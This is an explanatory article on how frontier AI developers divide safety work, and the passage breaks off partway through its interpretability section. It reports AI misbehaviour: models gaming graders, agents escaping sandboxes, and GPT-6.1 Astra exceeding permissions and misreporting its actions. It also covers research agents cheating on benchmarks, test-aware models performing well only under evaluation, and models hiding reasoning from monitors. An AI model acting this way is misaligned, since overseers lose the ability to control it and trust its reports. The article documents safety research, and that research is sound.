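# Safety functions inside frontier AI developers: what each team does and how the divisions differ

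## What kinds of safety work does an AI developer do?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies also employ people to reduce the harm the models could do, and all of this work is called safety. Some of these people design training methods, some run tests, some investigate abusive customers, and a few sit on committees that debate whether a model is ready.

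A safety function is a kind of safety work, whichever team does it. Companies often reorganise their teams, so functions are a more stable guide to the work. They are easiest to tell apart by following a model from training to daily use.

### The stages of a model's life

In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The network learns language, facts and skills, including dangerous ones. A developer who wants to keep some of these out can start by filtering the data.

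Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant. Staff show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can learn to exploit gaps in the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the remedies OpenAI proposed in September 2026, including cleaner training data and graders that penalise attempts to game the test environment.

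Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, covers twelve companies' frontier safety policies. These are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

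A company's own staff usually use a model before the public does, a stage called internal deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems at this stage. A badly behaved model could therefore do damage before it has any outside customers.

The developer releases the model to outsiders through an app or a programming interface for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The choice matters for safety because nobody can recall published weights or monitor everything people do with them. After release, people can use the model as long as anybody runs it.

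OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, sorts these stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main protection during research is sandboxing, which confines models to isolated computing environments. Internal deployment brings alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds defences against misuse at scale. According to the post, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

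### Kinds of risk

Misuse, the most straightforward kind of risk, occurs when a person uses the model to do harm. METR found biological weapons and cyberattacks among the threats that the policies name most often. In misaligned behaviour, the model itself acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by bypassing a restriction to finish a task. Accidents and errors can happen without ill intent, as when a model writes insecure code or misreads an instruction and deletes a folder. Wider social harm, such as discriminatory decisions, manipulation of opinion and upheaval in working life, builds up over many uses, even if no single use looks alarming. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats some such disruption as inseparable from progress and leaves the trade-offs to democratic decision-making.

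These kinds of work overlap. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may delete data because it misunderstood an instruction or because it ignored a limit, and the two can look the same to an observer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra puts data loss, unauthorised transactions and the circumvention of controls under a single heading.

Frontier safety policies differ in which risks they cover. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind's had a separate set of thresholds for misalignment. Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's listed unlawful discrimination. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written in 2026 with Californian and European law in mind, includes harmful manipulation. Such policies still largely leave out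 ordinary errors and most social harm, so other staff handle these under other rules.

### What each function is for

Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. They work mostly on post-training, where they choose which behaviour to reward and then test what the model learned.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to explain what it computes and why. They do most of this work during training and testing, on saved copies of the model called checkpoints.

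Preparedness is OpenAI's name for measuring whether a model could enable severe harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Other companies do this work under other names. It is part of the testing stage, when testers compare the model with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under a frontier safety policy.

Red teamers look for weaknesses in a model or system by trying to make it fail. They are busiest just before release, and they test again when the safeguards change.

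At every stage, security and monitoring staff limit what a model can access, guard its weights against theft, and watch what it does.

Responsible AI consists of principles, reviews and tools for keeping products fair, private, lawful and accountable. Policy staff do related work, writing the rules for models and customers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes responsible AI as an "upstream" approach that covers a system's whole life, though its reviews probably matter most shortly before release.

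Trust and safety teams set and enforce rules against users misusing a product, so their work belongs to the stage of use. Kelley and colleagues list policy design, threat analysis and content moderation among the roles on these teams, and note that many of these jobs resemble those in responsible AI.

Assurance means that people who did not do the work check whether safety claims are true. It can happen whenever a company makes such a claim, during a training run as well as at release.

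Safety committees read the other teams' findings and either advise on or decide whether a model may move to the next stage.

None of these functions needs a team of its own. In 2023 OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit that it was setting up a dedicated Preparedness team. A company spokesperson later described the same work as spread over several teams, with its governance under a committee (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). But when OpenAI board member Zico Kolter listed the company's safety groups during the court fight over OpenAI, there was once again a preparedness team among them (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). By OpenAI's account, the measuring continued throughout these changes.

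A team's name can also use a familiar safety term for a different kind of work. OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, which is not alignment in the technical sense. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven staff to other teams. People disagree about how misleading such names are and which of these jobs should be called safety work.

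### One risk, followed through every function

Some AI models, for example, can help break into computer systems. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison name cyberattacks or malware as a risk (Naver's refers to misuse more generally). The danger can come from a person who asks the model for help or from a model that breaks in unasked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its extra safety work on GPT-6 Astra to guard against both.

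Preparedness staff measure a model's dangerous abilities, and other staff must add safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment. A model at "Critical" opens a new route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

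Someone then has to write the rule, which is difficult because people who defend a network need much of the same help as people who attack it. At OpenAI, according to Kolter, a model policy team develops the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The rule also covers who gets access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers at first, with wider defensive use to follow. Responsible-AI reviewers have a natural interest in how safeguards burden legitimate users. Axios reports that OpenAI itself has warned that its safeguards may flag honest work by mistake.

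Alignment and safety researchers train the model to follow the rule. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes the Safety Research team's task as precisely building robust, safe behaviour into models. For Astra, this included training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The model must also stay within bounds when its own task gives it a reason to exceed them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or attack infrastructure outside their assignment.

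Interpretability lets developers examine what happens inside a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The need for such tools is growing. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that monitors read. The company concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond that text.

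The red team attacks the safeguards. Its members look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and rerun old ones to see whether they still work. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than Sol, but resistance can also get worse. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card of November 2026, in which the company says it changed the newer models' refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance had regressed. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

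Testing a model's hacking skills is itself dangerous, so security staff help contain the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that sandboxes alone could not contain its most capable systems. It now trains models without live internet access, has teams of its own models try to escape, and uses monitors that automatically pause the work if a model gets online.

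A committee reviews the release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Reviewers may one day work from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given step is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an aspiration and offers initial guidelines.

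Assurance staff check whether the developer's safety claims are true. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, one of four outside assessors OpenAI named in November 2026, will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal chat.

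After a model is released, the trust and safety team deals with how people use it. An investigator can ban an account that repeatedly asks for help with parts of the same computer intrusion. Tests before release could not have caught this, because the evidence is in the customer's behavior over time. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists the published findings of similar investigations into influence operations.

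According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it is normal for many people to work on one risk, because developers typically use several measures to avoid relying on any single one, and then test how well the measures work.

### Five points of comparison

As the intrusion example shows, the functions differ in the risks they cover and in what they examine. Preparedness testers study models, trust and safety investigators study users, responsible-AI reviewers study products, and outside assessors study the company and its claims. Staff also have different training, which affects what they notice, so a former fraud investigator and a machine-learning researcher will read the same log differently. Outputs range from research papers to account closures.

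A team's say in decisions is the hardest thing to tell from an organisation chart, because seniority is a poor guide to it. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, while an on-call team may stop a training run before a committee could meet. Under rules that Help Net Security described in August 2026, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

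The table gives the usual case for each function. Individual companies depart from it.

| Function | Risk mostly covered | Object examined | Staff's usual training | Main output | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Misaligned behaviour; misuse, through refusals | Model | Machine learning | Training methods, behaviour tests | Shapes the model; failed tests can hold it back |
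| Interpretability | Misaligned behaviour | Model (its internals) | Machine learning, mathematics, natural sciences | Papers, analysis tools, detectors | Supplies evidence |
| Preparedness | Severe misuse, loss of control | Model, with and without safeguards | Machine learning, biology, cybersecurity | Assessments against capability thresholds | Findings trigger safeguards |
| Red teaming | Misuse, misaligned behaviour | Model and its safeguards | Security, machine learning, subject expertise | Reports of failures, attacks to retest | Advises; serious findings can delay release |
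| Trust and safety | Misuse | User | Investigation, policy, content moderation | Usage rules, bans, enforcement reports | Decides on accounts, seldom on models |
| Responsible AI and policy | Errors, wider social harm | Product | Law, social science, ethics, engineering | Principles, product reviews, behaviour rules | Writes rules; can ask for changes before launch |
| Security and monitoring | Theft, escape, unauthorised actions | Model and the systems around it | Security engineering | Isolation, logs, alerts | Can pause a run or cut off access |
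| Assurance | Any risk on which the company makes a claim | Company | Evaluation, auditing, machine learning | Independent reports | Usually none over release; influence through publication |
| Safety committees | Severe risks under the company's policy | Company's evidence about a model | Mixed; mostly senior staff or directors | Recommendations, approvals | Recommends, decides or oversees |

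## What do alignment teams do?

Teams with "alignment" in their name do three different jobs. Some train current models to behave as the company wants. Some research how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Others audit finished models for deception or hidden aims. The jobs share tools and often people, but a company can do one well and another badly. For example, it may train a pleasant assistant but have little idea what that assistant would do unobserved.

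### Training a model to behave

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Staff collect requests like those users send, and the model writes two or more answers to each. People pick the better answer, following written guidelines. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the engineers assume that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. Finally, engineers use these scores as the reward for training the main model on new requests with reinforcement learning. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the main model would otherwise tend to produce strange text that scores highly but isn't useful.

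The method depends on how well people judge the model's answers. People like agreement, so a model trained on their choices can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. People also reward wrong answers when they cannot spot the error.

Human judgements are also slow and expensive. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model takes over much of the judging. It drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model. In the original experiments, a model judged harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness.

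### Who writes the target

Developers have to decide what good behaviour is before they can train models towards it. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, which Zico Kolter credited to a model policy team. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a wider process in which anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final updates. The two accounts are compatible if the policy team leads the drafting and many others contribute.

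The core of the document is a chain of command, which gives every instruction a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, so the model should refuse to help with a bomb no matter who asks. Most of the other rules are defaults that can be overridden. For example, the model should not be abusive by default, but it should generally roast a user who asks for it. The model may adjust its tone to the context without being asked, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. The document covers grey areas with worked examples. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without lecturing them about ethics.

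In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company also added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and dropped most of its detailed rules on style. Faithfulness means more than literal obedience. For example, a model comparing job offers may use a preference for regular hours that the user mentioned earlier, as long as it shows this and lets the user correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about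 difficult cases.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, is the main author of the version published in January 2026. It explains its reasoning at length and relies more on Claude's judgement than on rules, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens OpenAI's October revision to this approach, but the two companies still disagree. In March, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, and that it did not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argued that if a model chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, partly in case it faces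 situations that the rules don't cover.

Describing how a model should behave is a separate job from training it to behave that way. OpenAI deliberately leaves training recipes out of the Model Spec, and usually writes it for behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can accidentally teach the opposite of what the document asks for, and no training process covers every situation that real users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. To see how far its models lag behind the document, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios alongside its March account, covering as many of the document's assertions as possible with a few examples each.

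### Supervising a model that knows more than its judges

Human feedback stops working when the human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a reviewer with an hour to check ten thousand lines of code will reward code that looks tidy, whether or not it works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term "scalable oversight" for research on aligning models that are smarter than people.

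Some alignment researchers use AI to help people judge a model's work. For example, one model writes a program, and a second model, the critic, lists the flaws it finds and where they are. A person reads the program, checks the critic's list and gives a score, which is used in training as usual. To test whether the critic helps, researchers plant bugs and count how many reviewers catch with and without it. In 2024, OpenAI built such a critic, CriticGPT, and trained it partly on code in which contractors had hidden errors. A critic can report flaws that don't exist, and if it resembles the model it is checking, it may miss the same things.

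Researchers also need a way to practise supervising models more capable than humans before the problem becomes acute. In weak-to-strong experiments, a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how much this training closes the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. If the strong model merely copies the weak model's mistakes, humans may also struggle to supervise more capable systems. In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to do this training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

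### Auditing a model for hidden aims

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be good or the auditor may be poor. To tell which, researchers test auditors on a model with a known flaw. One group trains a model to pursue a hidden aim and avoid admitting it. Other teams, who do not know the aim, investigate for a fixed time and write down what they think it is. The first group then compares their answers with the actual aim.

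Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. The planted aim was to score well with the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their known quirks, even where this made answers worse for users. Three of the four teams found the aim. They could question the model, search its training data and examine its network with interpretability tools. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but less so for those without it. A flaw that arises by accident may also be harder to find than one planted deliberately.

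Newer tools are meant to speed up audits. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses an AI to hold long adversarial conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The company's alignment researchers have also developed introspection adapters, a technique for training a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. Anthropic says the technique also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

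OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. A model may realise it is in a fixed test and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how someone would monitor or reward a task respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the scores were useful for comparing models but unreliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

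Outside groups are starting to check this work. According to ITPro, OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 under which the evaluation group Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Another group, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

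If models can do research, a company could put them to work on alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this in August 2026 with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output)
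- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the results, which the agents shared on a forum and a leaderboard. The agents could not use benchmark data or simply have a stronger model generate the training examples, so any gain had to come from the method.

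The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so there was no point in fixing one and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

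The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

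Even so, neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary treats this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try, fail and adjust. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. The summary's two comparisons on deception are easy to confuse. On average, Claude closed 85% of the gap across several runs and six human researchers closed 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came fairly close without a retry. The researchers think the result supports dividing the labour, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods.

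They also gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point, and these did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction. This is weaker evidence against human guidance than it seems, because both groups of agents had read the same human-written literature, and much of their work refined it. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

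Another experiment was closer to Anthropic's real work. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, had 60 hours to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap using around 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure overstates the agents' advantage, because the production procedure has to deal with much more than these ten failures. The researchers also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

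A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded them. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark or hidden a step that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

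The larger doubt is whether agents can do alignment work that has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging it. Many alignment questions are vague and hard to check, so the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then train the next model in the false belief that it was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures with agreed measures. Their study is good evidence that agents can do much of the training job on failures people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that agents can work out how to oversee stronger models, where the difficulty is the lack of a reliable measure.

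### When alignment tests stop a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them accurately what it had done, and that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

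These were behavioural failures in a model that had otherwise improved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it would sometimes continue without asking permission and turn to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find. Persistence and restraint conflict in training because a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may come to treat a permission check as another obstacle.

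According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deception, and apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. So the trainers also learned what to fix from the tests that held back the release. When GPT-6.2 followed in November, OpenAI's published tests included whether a model hides or misrepresents the obstacles it met, exceeds its permissions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents.

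### Alignment groups at three companies

Anthropic's alignment researchers publish much of their work on their own blog, and a good deal of it concerns methods that other developers could use. Besides the auditing tools, recent work includes a finding that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Not all the researchers are permanent staff: of the three who conducted the August study, Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers, Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley, and only Kirchner was listed as Anthropic. The three also released their code so that other developers could use it.

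OpenAI's recent work focuses more on its own models and their failures. It lists studies of how training affects the usefulness of a model's written reasoning for oversight, and of why agents behave differently in tests and in real use. It also published a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six initial reports. It is harder to tell from the outside how OpenAI divides the work among its teams. Most accounts of the Astra decision present Jain as speaking for safety systems, while Engadget describes Jain as responsible for safety training, which overlaps with the Safety Research team's job.

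The split at Google DeepMind was unusually explicit, at least in August 2024. A Gemini Safety team worked on safety training for current Gemini models. A separate AGI Safety & Alignment team covered scalable oversight and interpretability, and also tested for dangerous capabilities, which would count as preparedness at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The company's April 2025 technical plan proposes both training models well and containing them in case the training fails. Its frontier safety policy of the same year sets levels for deceptive alignment, the risk of a model deliberately undermining human control. At the second level, automated monitoring is no longer enough.

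All three companies thus do all three jobs, though "alignment" has a broader meaning at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. But publications are an imperfect guide to effort, because training a commercial model produces fewer papers than research does, and companies have reasons to keep their best training methods private.

### Is this just product improvement?

A sceptic can fairly point out that developers would do much of this work anyway, for commercial reasons. Human feedback helped turn text predictors into assistants that people pay for. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not make things up, and Anthropic's list of ten alignment failures includes hallucination and sycophancy. On this view, the work is ordinary quality control, and calling it safety makes it sound nobler.

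The usual reply is that a developer needs to control its model's behaviour for both purposes. A coding agent that ignores a permission limit annoys a customer, and an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. Training a model to respect limits is part of the remedy in both cases. A company that cannot get its model to respect limits in ordinary office work has little reason to expect it to do so when the stakes are higher.

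The reply works well for training but less well for auditing and oversight research. Customers quickly complain about a lazy model, but they don't notice a hidden aim that has not yet shown itself, and finding one earns little money. Auditing and oversight research therefore depend more on a company's willingness to fund work that brings no commercial return. The two purposes can also conflict directly, as they did when OpenAI did not ship GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was better at finishing its work.

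## Is interpretability a safety function or basic science?

Alignment auditors borrow many of their tools from interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network arrives at its answers. Engineers set up the training, but they don't write those steps or choose what each of the network's billions of numbers does. Working out what the numbers do is therefore research. People in the field disagree about how closely that research should be tied to safety problems, and a team's view affects which projects it picks and how long it spends on them.

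### How researchers take a model apart

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use and add to. Researchers want to know which patterns in these activations stand for which concepts. They call such a pattern a feature.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) why trying to understand a network by studying single neurons mostly failed. A few neurons had a clear meaning, but the great majority responded to many unrelated words and ideas. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

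To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first one's activations. It learns a huge dictionary of patterns and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …, with nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, … equal to zero

Researchers, or another AI model they use, then read the texts that activate each pattern and label it. Anthropic found over 30 million of these patterns, called features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

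Researchers next try to find out how features act on one another. A group of features that together carry out a step of reasoning is called a circuit. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". By April 2025, Anthropic had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

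A plausible explanation of a circuit can still be wrong, because a feature may become active alongside the real cause without contributing to the answer. Researchers therefore change the feature and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The answer is 8, and the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found the pattern for "spider" partway through the layers. They proposed that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If so, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network, and changing nothing else, should change the answer to 6, and it did. If the pattern had only mirrored a calculation that happened elsewhere,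 Claude would still have answered 8. The swap shows that the second step uses this pattern, although it doesn't prove that the step uses nothing else.

### The case for science

Anthropic, in its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, compares the work to doing biology or neuroscience on neural networks, with microscopes the team builds itself. It asks for a strong record in any scientific field and warns that the field's first textbook is years away. OpenAI describes its team's style as "curiosity-driven" in its advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability*. Staff at rival companies also publish together, as scientists do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from universities and non-profits.

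Knowledge of how networks compute has uses other than safety. Amodei mentions lenders, who must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, and biologists, who want to know what a model has learned about proteins. He also says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. A developer could also use the same knowledge to make a model more capable.

People who see interpretability as basic science want researchers to follow interesting questions without first explaining what the answers are for. They argue that the most important discoveries often come from exploration whose use nobody could have predicted.

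### The case for safety

Amodei argues that testers looking for deceit cannot rely on a model's outward behaviour. He compares doing so to asking people whether they are terrorists. Internal activity offers evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. He would like developers to scan a model much as a doctor scans a patient, looking for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, then treat any problems they find and scan again.

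Anthropic calls interpretability one of its core research bets on AI safety, and believes that a mechanistic understanding is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. On this view, even abstract interpretability research counts as safety work, because it is needed to build a tool that can scan models for problems. In 2025 Amodei bet that such a tool would exist within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive before the tool did.

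This explains why Anthropic pays for the research. There is now some evidence on the separate question of whether it has made any model safer.

### What internal tools have added to audits

In the planted-aim exercise that Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the teams that could look inside the model succeeded, but it is hard to say how much interpretability helped. Those teams also had the training data, a small part of which was the invented documents the organisers had used to plant the aim.

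Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers admire the exercise but point out that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. An aim that arose by accident would leave no such documents to find. Amodei claims only that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

A stronger case comes from a real release. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic intervened with a steering vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. They derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the tests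 ran:

new activation = old activation − strength × (activation on prompt A − activation on prompt B)

With part of its test awareness removed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The vector might have carried some notion of misbehaviour as well as of being tested, in which case the intervention itself caused part of the 8%. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened here, but they think anyone using the method has to check for this.

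The Sonnet result is good evidence that these researchers do safety work, because an audit had stopped measuring what it was meant to and they partly repaired it. It is weaker evidence that safety requires deep understanding, because they could suppress Sonnet's recognition of a test without knowing how that recognition worked. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than the vector from two prompts.

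Probes are simpler again. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads an activation and gives it a score:

score = w₁ × number₁ + w₂ × number₂ + … + b

Engineers fit the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) and the constant b on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Google's defences against misuse of Gemini include probes. The classifiers that inspect OpenAI's models at every token use the same kind of evidence. Developers can use a probe to detect something that resembles earlier harmful requests, but not to explain what the model is computing.

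### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into something a person could read. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when the prompts used jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for the hardest test. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

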